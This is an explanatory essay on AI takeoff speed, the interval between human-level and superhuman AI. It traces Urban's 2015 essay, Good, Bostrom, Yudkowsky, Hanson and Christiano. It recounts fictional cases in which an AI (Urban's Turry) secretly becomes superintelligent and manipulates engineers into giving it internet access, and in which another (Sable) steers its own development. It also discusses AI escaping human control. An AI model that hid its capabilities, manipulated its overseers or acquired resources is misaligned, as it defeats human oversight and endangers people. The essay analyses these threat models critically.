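# How long between human-level and superhuman AI? Tim Urban's 2015 question and the debate over a fast takeoff

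## What the interval is and how its length is measured

Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task as well as a capable person. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best people in practically every intellectual field. Researchers disagree about whether the transition from AGI to ASI would take days, years or decades. They call this transition "takeoff" and describe it as fast or slow depending on how long it lasts.

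In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, in a passage reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long such an explosion would take in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the blogger Tim Urban brought the question to a mass audience a year later. People who build AI systems have since taken it up too. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the question.

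### Start lines and end lines

The term AGI was coined twice and still has no settled meaning. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that could stand in for human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation, a definition reprinted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

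*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the think tank RAND, lists eight rival definitions. Language models drafted the report and the authors checked it. OpenAI's charter uses most economically valuable work as the threshold. Surveys of AI researchers tend to use "high-level machine intelligence", which the RAND report describes both as AI that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person and as AI that outperforms people at every task. A stricter definition, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), requires a system to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive work. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead adapted psychological tests and scored models against a well-educated adult, which gave GPT-4 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent.

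The choice of threshold for human-level AI can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor. Some of that 69-year gap is real, because automating labor also requires economies to deploy the machines. But deployment probably doesn't explain all of it, and different framings of a single definition shifted answers by 10 to 15 years.

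Definitions of superintelligence vary too. Bostrom's definition, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) paraphrases it, covers any intellect significantly superior to humanity in all practical domains, including scientific creativity and social skills. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), places AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Its ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner. A machine that only equaled human experts in every field would fall between the report's AGI and its ASI.

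The length of the interval also depends on whether running human-level AI faster or in many copies counts as superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, describes a "speed superintelligence" that does what a person does, only faster. A company with one human-level program could also run many copies of it, and Genewein and colleagues allow a collective of millions of copies to count as a single ASI. On that reading, the number of chips available when AGI arrives affects how soon superintelligence follows, even if no individual copy becomes more intelligent.

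### Rival yardsticks

Bostrom measured takeoff in calendar time. The companion notes *Superintelligence 6* list his classes as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). He measured from human level to "strong superintelligence", which lies beyond the point where one system is as capable as all of human civilization and is therefore a much later endpoint than "better than the best humans". The looser terms "soft" and "hard" don't match these classes. A takeoff of a few months is moderate for Bostrom but hard in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate.

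Tom Davidson starts the interval earlier. In a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, he measured the years from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. AI could readily automate a task if the switch would be profitable, organizations could finish it within a year by making it a priority, and enough computing power existed to run the AI copies that would replace the people. Davidson admits that 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. At 5 percent, a single success such as driverless cars could mark the start, and at 50 percent, AI might already have transformed the economy. He chose this period because he thinks there is more disagreement about the years before human level. Davidson's takeoff ends about where Bostrom's begins, so the same person could expect the first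 to last ten years and the second ten days.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measures takeoff by the growth of the world economy instead of the abilities of the machines. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The term is relative, since a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of past world output for anything faster than Christiano's "slow". He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, the earlier of which roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture. Output is easy to measure, but it can lag behind AI abilities. Davidson concedes in his Open Philanthropy report that abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks hold back their effect on GDP.

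Researchers also ask whether progress is continuous, meaning that it stays close to the earlier trend. They can express a break from that trend in years. If the best score on a test had been rising by five points a year and one new model raised it by fifty, that would be a ten-year jump. Many people say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one, which causes a lot of confusion because a smooth takeoff can still be fast. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* makes this complaint in its title.

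Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued over takeoff in what is now called the Foom debate ("foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway takeoff). Part of their dispute, which *Superintelligence 6* summarizes, was whether a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. That question is about the leader's margin over everyone else, which is separate from how long the takeoff lasts. One company could lead throughout a twenty-year takeoff, or ten companies could stay level through a three-month one.

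### One history, three lengths

A hypothetical timeline shows the differences. In January 2030, AI can readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks. In February 2034, a system matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. In January 2036, a system equals the best professionals at all of them, and there are enough chips to run as many copies as the economy could use. In February 2036, a system outperforms organizations of tens of thousands of experts.

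| Start line | End line | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks (January 2030) | AI could automate 100 percent (January 2036) | Six years |
| AI matches the median person (February 2034) | AI outperforms very large groups of experts (February 2036) | Two years |
| AI matches the best professionals (January 2036) | AI outperforms very large groups of experts (February 2036) | One month |

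All three rows describe the same events. Applying Christiano's test also requires figures for world output, which the table doesn't give. Suppose world output doubles between the start of 2033 and the end of 2036, and first doubles within a single year in 2038. The takeoff is then slow by his test, even though one row of the table gives an interval of one month. If output instead grows at 3 percent a year until the end of 2037 and doubles in 2038, the takeoff is fast, although the machines gained their abilities on the same dates. The dates also don't show whether one company was ahead, or whether anyone extrapolating from 2029 would have been surprised.

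The length of the takeoff limits what lawmakers can do. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law could act during the six-year takeoff, would barely finish within the two-year one, and could only use its existing powers during the one-month takeoff. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had. They also distinguish the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on society. Safety and security rules have to be timed to when the capability first exists, because a dangerous system can do harm before its general release, while labor and education policy can wait until the economic effects appear.

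### Self-improvement and explosion

Much of the disagreement about length concerns what happens when AI does AI research. The general term is recursive self-improvement, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that people use it inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost everything since the dawn of humanity. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The introductory site AISafety.info describes both a single program that writes smarter versions of itself and a whole economy that spends its AI profits on better AI. The useful sense is the broad one, in which AI contributes to the development of better AI, which then contributes more. This ranges from assisting researchers to replacing them. A version of it is already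 happening, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that AI companies report faster internal research from using AI.

An intelligence explosion also requires the loop to be strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. Here *A* is the efficiency of AI algorithms, and the number of human researchers and the supply of chips are held fixed. If a one percent rise in *A* raises the pace of new improvements by less than one percent, the growth rate of *A* falls toward zero. If it raises the pace by exactly one percent, *A* grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If it raises the pace by more than one percent, each doubling takes less time than the last.

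If the elasticity is a constant 1.32 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes about 20 percent less time than the one before (9.6 months, then 7.7, and so on). The infinite series adds up to 60 months, so on paper efficiency becomes infinite after five years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the case where capabilities go to infinity in finite time, and call the milder condition "self-sustaining acceleration". Most other writers use "explosion" for both. Genewein and colleagues add that real systems typically run into frictions long before capabilities become infinite, which bends the growth curve into an S shape.

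A software intelligence explosion is one that needs no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. This version matters most for short intervals. Full automation of AI research does not guarantee it, contrary to what Good thought, because progress could still slow down if each new idea is enough harder to find than the last.

### The quantities in the forecasts

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, because chips provide roughly 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year and developers spend roughly 2.5 times as much. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less calculation. Genewein and colleagues cautiously put it at threefold a year and cite an estimate of sixfold. Cunningham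 and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when GPT-2 was released, and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If software becomes ten times more efficient over five years, one calculation at the end is worth ten at the beginning. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, rounded down from 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25. It measures what goes into a model rather than how capable the model is, and they think steady exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability.

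AI companies need chips to test research ideas, as well as to train the finished model and serve it to customers. The share used for testing ideas is called experiment compute. Because it is limited, research uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work of human AI researchers, is larger than the speed-up in overall progress. If a researcher spends half her time writing code, an AI that wrote all of it instantly would give an uplift of two, however good the code was. But if she and her colleagues then had to queue for chips to test twice as many ideas, progress would speed up by less than a factor of two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* observes that each frontier developer reports different statistics, which makes companies' public figures on this point hard to compare.

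Two measures of capability come up often, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that both have flaws. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Individual benchmarks go out of date as models reach the maximum score, and a combined scale allows comparison between old and new models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. But ECI points have no natural unit, and no score marks human level.

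The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In December 2025, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours at a 50 percent success rate. This means that the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about that long, not that it worked unattended for five hours. At a stricter success rate, its horizon would be shorter.

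## Urban's 2015 essay and the case for a jump within hours to months

Tim Urban, an outsider to the subject, writes and illustrates the blog Wait But Why, where he published the first part of *The AI Revolution* on 22 January 2015. By the time the second part came out, the first had been shared 22,000 times on social media, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post also titled *The AI Revolution*. The post predicted that Urban's essay would be the go-to popular introduction to AI risk for the next few years.

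Urban sorted AI into three grades: artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), AGI and ASI. ANI does one kind of job, such as filtering spam or playing chess, and was already everywhere by 2015. Urban thought a machine would spend very little time at the AGI grade. He gave two main reasons in the first part of the essay, which ChatGPT Lab reprints beside a Japanese translation.

One of Urban's arguments was that a machine with exactly human intelligence would still have large advantages over people. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of 2015 ran at two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Computers also don't get tired, their owners can add memory, and networked computers can share whatever any one of them learns.

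The ten-million figure is misleading because a computer may need an enormous number of cycles to do what a brain does in one moment. Urban's other numbers imply a much smaller advantage. He used the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate that a brain performs about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, and he noted that the fastest supercomputer then, China's Tianhe-2, performed about 34 quadrillion. By those figures, Tianhe-2, which cost $390 million and drew 24 megawatts, could have run a human mind at roughly three times its normal speed.

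His other reason was that the range of human ability is narrow. On a scale that runs from insects to superintelligence, Einstein and a "village idiot" (a phrase Urban took from Bostrom) sit almost side by side, though people think of Einstein as vastly cleverer. An AI climbing that scale would look like a clever animal for years, then match the least capable people and, very soon afterwards, pass Einstein. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, traces the comparison to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

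In the second part of the essay, on Wait But Why, Urban drew intelligence as a staircase, with chimps one step below people. A machine two steps above people would be as far beyond people as people are beyond chimps. He guessed that an AI might take years to climb from the chimp step to the next one, but only hours per step once it was two steps above people. At ten steps above, it might be jumping four steps every second. He admitted in a footnote that he had placed the animals without numerical data.

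The staircase is also hard to reconcile with Urban's earlier point that multiplying ten-digit numbers was easy for computers, while telling a dog from a cat was spectacularly difficult. With abilities this uneven, a machine can't be placed on a single step. By the time it matched a small child at everything, it would be far beyond adults at many things. If the interval starts when the machine is as good as a person at every task, this unevenness shortens it, because the machine's other skills would already be past human level when its weakest skill reached it. Much of the climb would therefore have happened before anyone declared the machine an AGI.

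### Hours in the story, decades in the estimate

Urban illustrated the jump with a short scenario, which he introduced with the words "this could happen". After decades of work, a computer understands the world as well as a four-year-old does. Within an hour it produces the theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, which no physicist has yet been able to do. Ninety minutes later it is an artificial superintelligence, "170,000 times more intelligent than a human".

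In Urban's story, an AI goes from a child's level to superintelligence in two and a half hours. Urban didn't say what the figure of 170,000 measures, and no accepted unit of intelligence would give it a meaning. The starting point is also odd, because a four-year-old falls well short of AGI. The two and a half hours therefore cover more than the step from AGI to ASI.

The second part tells another story of a fast jump. A 15-person startup builds Turry, a machine that practices writing a thank-you note by hand. Turry improves over several weeks, secretly becomes superintelligent, and persuades the engineers to connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth is dead. Urban called Turry's jump to superintelligence a fast takeoff, Bostrom's term for one that takes minutes, hours or days.

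Urban himself estimated that superintelligence would arrive about 20 years after AGI. He based this on a survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts how likely superintelligence was to follow AGI within two years and within 30. The median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent, and Urban guessed that the probability would reach 50 percent at about 20 years. He added 20 years to the experts' median date for AGI, 2040, and got 2060 for superintelligence.

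The guess is rough. A straight line between the two answers crosses 50 percent at about 19 years, which is close to Urban's figure. On a logarithmic scale, where going from two years to four is as big a step as going from 15 to 30, the line crosses at about 11 years. Both results are far longer than two and a half hours. Kurzweil, the most optimistic thinker Urban discussed at length, expected AGI by 2029 and a world transformed by ASI by 2045, which leaves up to 16 years between them.

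Urban also overstated Bostrom's certainty by writing that Bostrom considered a fast takeoff the most likely scenario. Katja Grace's chapter notes, *Superintelligence 6*, report Bostrom's conclusion as "fast or medium", with a slow takeoff still possible. Bostrom's medium takeoff lasts months to years, so the difference matters a good deal to anyone planning a response.

Readers seem to have remembered Urban's scenario of a jump within hours. In February 2015 Kottke recommended both parts of the essay on his blog, in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. He quoted the four-year-old, the 90 minutes, the 170,000-fold intelligence and the 2040 date for AGI, but left out the 20-year interval and the 2060 date for superintelligence. The training organization BlueDot Impact later recorded the first part of Urban's *The AI Revolution* as a course reading, describing it as an account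 of how AI could "rapidly self-improve from human-level to superintelligent capabilities". In *Now is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity*, Wang (2025) recalled the essay's diagrams of progress getting ever steeper.

Three readers are too few to generalize from, but the essay's layout would have encouraged the same result in others. The two-and-a-half-hour story comes near the end of the first part, while the 20-year estimate appears only in the second, among the survey statistics, so anyone who stopped after the first part never saw the estimate.

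### Good and Vinge

Urban popularized an argument I. J. Good made in 1965, that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design a better machine.

Good's argument doesn't show that the better machine would arrive quickly. If the first machine needed ten years to design a successor that was one percent better, and the successor needed ten years to find the next one percent, his reasoning would still hold, but nobody would call the result an explosion. His argument contains no quantity for calculating how long an explosion would last.

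The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave a reason to expect the jump to be fast, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth. He wrote that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because a species has to try things in the real world and let the failures die. People can imagine "what if" and discard a bad idea without acting on it. Vinge thought machines that ran such simulations far faster than brains do would bring a change as large as the one that separated humans from animals.

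The abstract of Vinge's essay, reproduced as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), predicts that the technology to create superhuman intelligence will exist within 30 years and that the human era will end "shortly after". No superintelligence existed by 2023, which counts against his date but is little evidence about "shortly after", since that interval hadn't begun.

Vinge's comparison offers some evidence about thinking but weaker evidence about everything else. A chemist who imagines a thousand reactions still has to run some of them, and an AI researcher has to train some models to find out whether an idea works. As Grace notes, the writer Kevin Kelly raised this objection to fast takeoff, expecting that if thought sped up, progress would soon have to wait for slower processes.

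### Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky tried to fill a gap in Good's argument with his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asked what return a mind gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He treated the size of that return as an open problem and looked for evidence in biology, economics and the history of technology.

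Yudkowsky's most important evidence was human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split several million years ago, a short time by evolutionary standards. Human brains ended up about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, with much the same parts, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. He reasoned that if intelligence became drastically harder to improve as it rose, each further gain should have required far more time or brain tissue. He found no sign of that between the common ancestor and modern humans. He also argued that a designer who understood minds ought to do better than evolution, which has no foresight.

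This is good evidence that small changes to a brain can have huge consequences, but weaker evidence about how quickly they follow. Modern humans lived for a couple of hundred thousand years before they had writing, and much of what separates an engineer from a chimpanzee is knowledge that earlier people discovered and passed on. If the decisive change was the ability to accumulate culture, an AI trained on human writing already has most of that benefit and can't gain it again. Paul Christiano later replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to produce technology, so we can infer little from it about engineers who are trying to produce it.

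Yudkowsky also relied on three advantages machines have over people. It takes more than 20 years to raise and educate one scientist, but a company can copy a trained program as fast as it can move the file. A program can also run faster on faster chips. Finally, the world might already have many more chips than the first human-level program needs, which researchers call a hardware overhang. In that case, the program's owners, or the program itself, could multiply its computing power overnight without waiting for new chips to be made.

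Extra copies help most with work that divides into separate pieces, while extra speed also helps when each step depends on the one before. Yudkowsky doubted that crowds could make up for a lack of individual ability, and pointed to the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. A hardware overhang can produce a very sudden jump, but only once. After the program is using all the spare chips, further growth has to come from better software or new chips.

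### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom put the argument into a formula in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. Before the system reaches human level, nearly all the effort comes from people. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which most of it comes from the system itself. After that, a smarter system supplies more effort, which makes it smarter still.

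Some made-up numbers can illustrate the formula. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, with human level at 1, and suppose that people working on it at a constant rate could raise *I* by 1 each year. If recalcitrance is constant, the system takes 99 years to reach 100.

If the system now does all the work, with effort equal to its own intelligence, and nothing else changes, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*. The solution is exponential growth, *I* = e^*t*. Intelligence doubles every 8.3 months and reaches 100 after 4.6 years.

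If recalcitrance also halves each time the system's intelligence doubles, the equation is d*I*/d*t* = *I*². The solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*). The first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. Under the formula, intelligence passes 100 just before the end of the first year and becomes infinite at the end of it.

| How recalcitrance changes when the system does all the work | From 1 to 2 | From 1 to 100 |
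|---|---|---|
| Halves each time intelligence doubles | 6 months | Just under 1 year |
| Stays constant | 8.3 months | 4.6 years |
| Doubles each time intelligence doubles | 1 year | 99 years |
| Quadruples each time intelligence doubles | 18 months | About 5,000 years |

In the third row the feedback loop is fully closed, but the system progresses no faster than a team of people working at a constant rate, because it gets better at research exactly as fast as the research gets harder. Urban had reported this possibility, citing skeptics who thought each step in intelligence might be exponentially harder than the last. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio raised a version of it in a 2015 interview that Brundage quotes. He suspected that AI might run into a "wall" of growing complexity that human intelligence may face too, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite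 their bigger brains.

All the times in the table depend on the assumed starting speed. If the system initially improves by 10 percent a year instead of 100, they are all ten times longer, so the case with constant recalcitrance takes 46 years. If it initially improves by 100 percent a day, that case takes less than five days.

The same arithmetic shows how fast Urban's machine must improve if it is at human level when the final 90 minutes begin. With constant recalcitrance, it must double its intelligence about every five minutes to reach 170,000 times human level. With falling recalcitrance, the first doubling can take 45 minutes. Either way, a machine that has only just equaled its designers must double its intelligence in under an hour, when the designers needed decades to bring it that far. That starting speed has to come from something other than the shape of the curve, such as an enormous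 advantage in thinking speed, a stock of idle chips or one missing insight.

Bostrom thought several such sources were plausible. Recalcitrance could be very low if researchers lacked only one key idea. It could also be low for knowledge, because a human-level machine that reads quickly could absorb the internet, and for hardware, because the machine's owners could buy more. He also expected effort to rise sharply, since a human-level machine would attract money and talent even before the crossover.

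Grace wrote the argument out in ten steps and said she didn't think it held. The formula is true by definition, so it can't predict the speed of a takeoff until someone measures effort and recalcitrance. She was most doubtful about the period before the crossover. Effort goes up in many fields when investors get excited, and most of those fields don't make explosive progress.

Grace used Google in 2014 to show how far away the crossover could be. Suppose Google made its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its employees spent half a percent of their working time searching. The company would save 0.05 percent of its working time, so its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast, which is recursive self-improvement but far too weak to matter. In a simple model, she also found that a project drawing mostly on the outside world didn't reach the crossover until it was as big as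 the rest of the world.

Grace also looked for evidence on the effect of effort, choosing renewable energy as a test before she knew the answer. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but technical progress responded surprisingly little, and some of its curves were almost straight lines. Brundage cites this as a reason to doubt Bostrom's formula. It's weak evidence, because it covers one industry and Grace said she hadn't looked further into the cause. AI research might respond to extra effort very differently, especially if the effort comes from millions of tireless copies.

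### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson had made the most developed objection years earlier, in the Foom debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought one AI project could go from obscurity to overwhelming superiority in days or weeks. Hanson thought that was very unlikely, because of how innovation normally works.

Hanson thinks most progress is the sum of many small improvements that different people make in different places. A firm that builds better computers relies on other firms for software, machine tools, electricity and trained staff. It sells its own improvements and buys theirs, and a project that tried to make all its own inputs would fall behind the ones that traded. He applied the same reasoning to minds in a 2014 post that Brundage quotes, writing that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's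 no one place to improve it".

Hanson also asked why earlier tools hadn't set off explosive growth. In the 1960s, the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for thinking, then using those tools to build still better ones. His group produced very influential work, including the computer mouse, but it did not pull far ahead of the rest of the economy.

Yudkowsky replied that writing, science and computers had all made people more productive without changing the human brain. An AI that improved its own thinking would be improving what those tools had left unchanged, so he thought past economic growth was a poor guide. He also doubted that AI projects would trade improvements the way firms trade parts, because two AIs with different designs might have as much trouble swapping mental modules as two animals would have swapping organs.

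He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was eventually about 1.0006 times as large as the one before, so the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. If the factor had been just below 1, the reaction would have died out. Grace's imaginary Google has a similar factor, 1.0005, but hers is the speed-up from one product improvement, which might take months and doesn't guarantee another. Fermi's reaction grew without anyone needing a new idea, and each generation took a fraction of a second.

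Hanson also thought change could be fast. In an article for *IEEE Spectrum* that same year, he suggested that machine intelligence might lead the world economy to double every week to every month, compared with about every 15 years at the time. He expected the whole economy to speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected one machine to outpace it. Either scenario would leave governments little time to react.

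### What large trained models changed

In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a program that reads its own source code, improves it, and immediately runs the new version. But the abilities of today's leading systems lie mainly in billions of numbers, called weights, that a training process adjusts automatically. Nobody can read the weights and fix a model's reasoning the way a programmer fixes a bug, and there is no evidence that a model can do this to itself. A model can help write the training code for its successor, but training that successor can take weeks or months on thousands of expensive chips.

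This makes each turn of the loop much slower. If a new generation takes three months to train and is twice as capable as the last, ten doublings take two and a half years, however quickly the model thinks between training runs. Companies can also improve an existing model, for example by giving it better tools, which takes less time. But going from a child's intelligence to superintelligence in two and a half hours would require a way to improve without any large training runs.

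The idea that a human-level machine would not yet have read the internet has fared worst. In 2014, a commenter on Grace's notes asked why such a system wouldn't already have read most of it on the way to human level. Language models did take in vast amounts of text while they were still much worse than people at most intellectual work, so this source of sudden growth has largely gone.

The hardware overhang argument looks weaker for the same reason. Developers already spend heavily on computing power, so the first human-level system is unlikely to run on a small machine while many others sit idle. Urban's 15-person startup also seems unlikely to lead the field. He wrote that many techniques for building AI didn't need much capital and that work could go on unmonitored in "the nooks and crannies of society".

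The argument about copying has held up much better. Training a large model takes far more computation than running it once, so a company that has just trained a human-level system will have enough chips to run many copies. Good's central premise has also become more practical, because AI systems now help design AI and don't have to rewrite their own weights to do it.

Hanson's predictions have also had mixed results. He expected intelligence to come from many separate modules, with no single way to improve them all. Language models improved at translation, programming and mathematics together when developers made them larger and trained them on more data, which looks a lot like a single way to improve intelligence. But he also expected that no project would get far ahead of all the others, and several companies have stayed fairly close to one another.

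Yudkowsky restated his case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They accept that engineers now grow AI systems instead of crafting them line by line, and find this a further reason for alarm, because the engineers understand the training process but not the mind it produces. They keep the comparison with chimpanzees and the point that machines have an advantage in speed and copying. They still think AI systems could build smarter AI systems, but the self-rewriting program is no longer central to their argument.

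The book's fictional AI, Sable, illustrates the change. It gains its dangerous abilities from a new training method and a huge number of chips. At first it delays building a smarter successor because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals, a problem Turry doesn't face in Urban's 2015 essay. If a real system had the same worry and some control over its own development, the move from human-level to superhuman AI could take longer than the technology alone would require.

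With that change, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument no longer depends on a takeoff within hours. They warn that people will lose control of machines much smarter than themselves, and that could happen after several years of progress if nobody learned how to control the machines in that time. They decline to predict when superintelligence will arrive. They compare the problem to an ice cube in hot water, where anyone can predict that the ice will melt without knowing where each molecule will go.

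## The case for change that is fast but continuous

Paul Christiano took up the gradualist side of Hanson's 2008 debate with Yudkowsky in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay on his blog. He agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would help build better AI and that growth would eventually run away, but disagreed about the years before that point.

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI first. That version would still be very useful, so people would use it, and it would increase growth and military power almost as much as the better system would. The world will therefore already be changing very fast by the time the extremely powerful AI arrives.

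He applies the same reasoning to AI research. Before any AI is very good at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and companies will already be using it. Suppose the first useful assistants make AI progress 10 percent faster, their successors make it 50 percent faster, and the next generation doubles it. Good's machine that designs a better machine would still appear, but by the time any system could make progress a hundred times faster, the field would have been speeding up for some time.

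Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells an exchange in which Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why chips should keep doubling in density every 18 months if their designers thought a million times faster than people. Such designers would do 18 months of thinking in about 47 seconds. By Christiano's reasoning, designers who thought ten times faster would come first, and chips would be well ahead of the old schedule before designers who thought a million times faster existed.

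### How fast "slow" is

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He expects this to happen, and he also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years.

| Time to double | Growth per year | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years (about the present rate) | 2.8 percent | 132 |
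| 8 years | 9.1 percent | 238 |
| 4 years | 18.9 percent | 566 |
| 2 years | 41.4 percent | 3,200 |
| 1 year | 100 percent | 102,400 |

If the world economy doubled every four years, it would grow about 23-fold in 18 years, whereas at the present rate it would grow by about two-thirds.

The four-year period can begin with ordinary growth. If output grew by 3, 10, 25 and 50 percent in successive years, it would slightly more than double, and it could then double again in the fifth year. The world would go from ordinary growth to annual doubling in four years and still pass the four-year test, although this path would contradict Christiano's similar expectation about eight-year and two-year doublings.

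A later Astral Codex Ten post on Davidson's 2023 report compares fast but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimeter away. Davidson predicted that takeoff, which he measured from AI that can do 20 percent of tasks to AI that can do all of them, would last about three years. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

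Christiano cared about the distinction because it affects how much warning people get. In a slow takeoff, researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments can see that an enormous change is under way. In a fast one, safety methods have to work on the first attempt, and whoever builds the first very powerful system might gain control over everyone else.

### How often technologies jump

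Christiano's first step depends on how technologies usually develop, but he gave few specific cases. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for exceptions in a 2020 study. They collected suggestions of technologies that seemed to have advanced abruptly, then assembled historical data on measures such as ship size, building height and the time a message took to cross the Atlantic. For each new record, they calculated how many years the earlier trend would have needed to reach it.

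They found ten events that clearly put at least one measure more than 100 years ahead of its trend, and several dozen smaller or less certain jumps. The ten included the first nuclear weapons, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the first nonstop transatlantic flight and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

So large jumps do happen. But Grace's team searched where jumps seemed likely, so its count of ten presumably overstates how common they are in ordinary technologies.

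The size of a jump also depended heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years of progress ahead of earlier explosives in energy released per unit of weight, but the team found no clear jump in energy per dollar. Yudkowsky often cites the atomic bomb as a technology with no weaker version to give warning, and he is right if the measure is how much one aircraft can destroy. Christiano expects AI to behave more like the cost measure, because companies work hard to make AI useful for the money and won't leave a huge, easy improvement unused.

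The study can't settle the argument about AI. None of those explosives or ships did research, so none of them could speed up the invention of its own successor. A record of smooth progress also doesn't limit how fast later progress can be.

### Yudkowsky's objection to weak precursors

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage in an online chat and then argued about it with Christiano. He accepted that someone looking back could always find a slightly worse precursor, but he rejected Christiano's further claim that the precursor would have had nearly as large an effect.

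Yudkowsky thought precursors to major inventions often had almost no effect. He argued that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't just slightly slower versions of the Flyer, and that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano preferred the examples of chess programs, computers and ships, which had improved gradually. Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always find another comparison.

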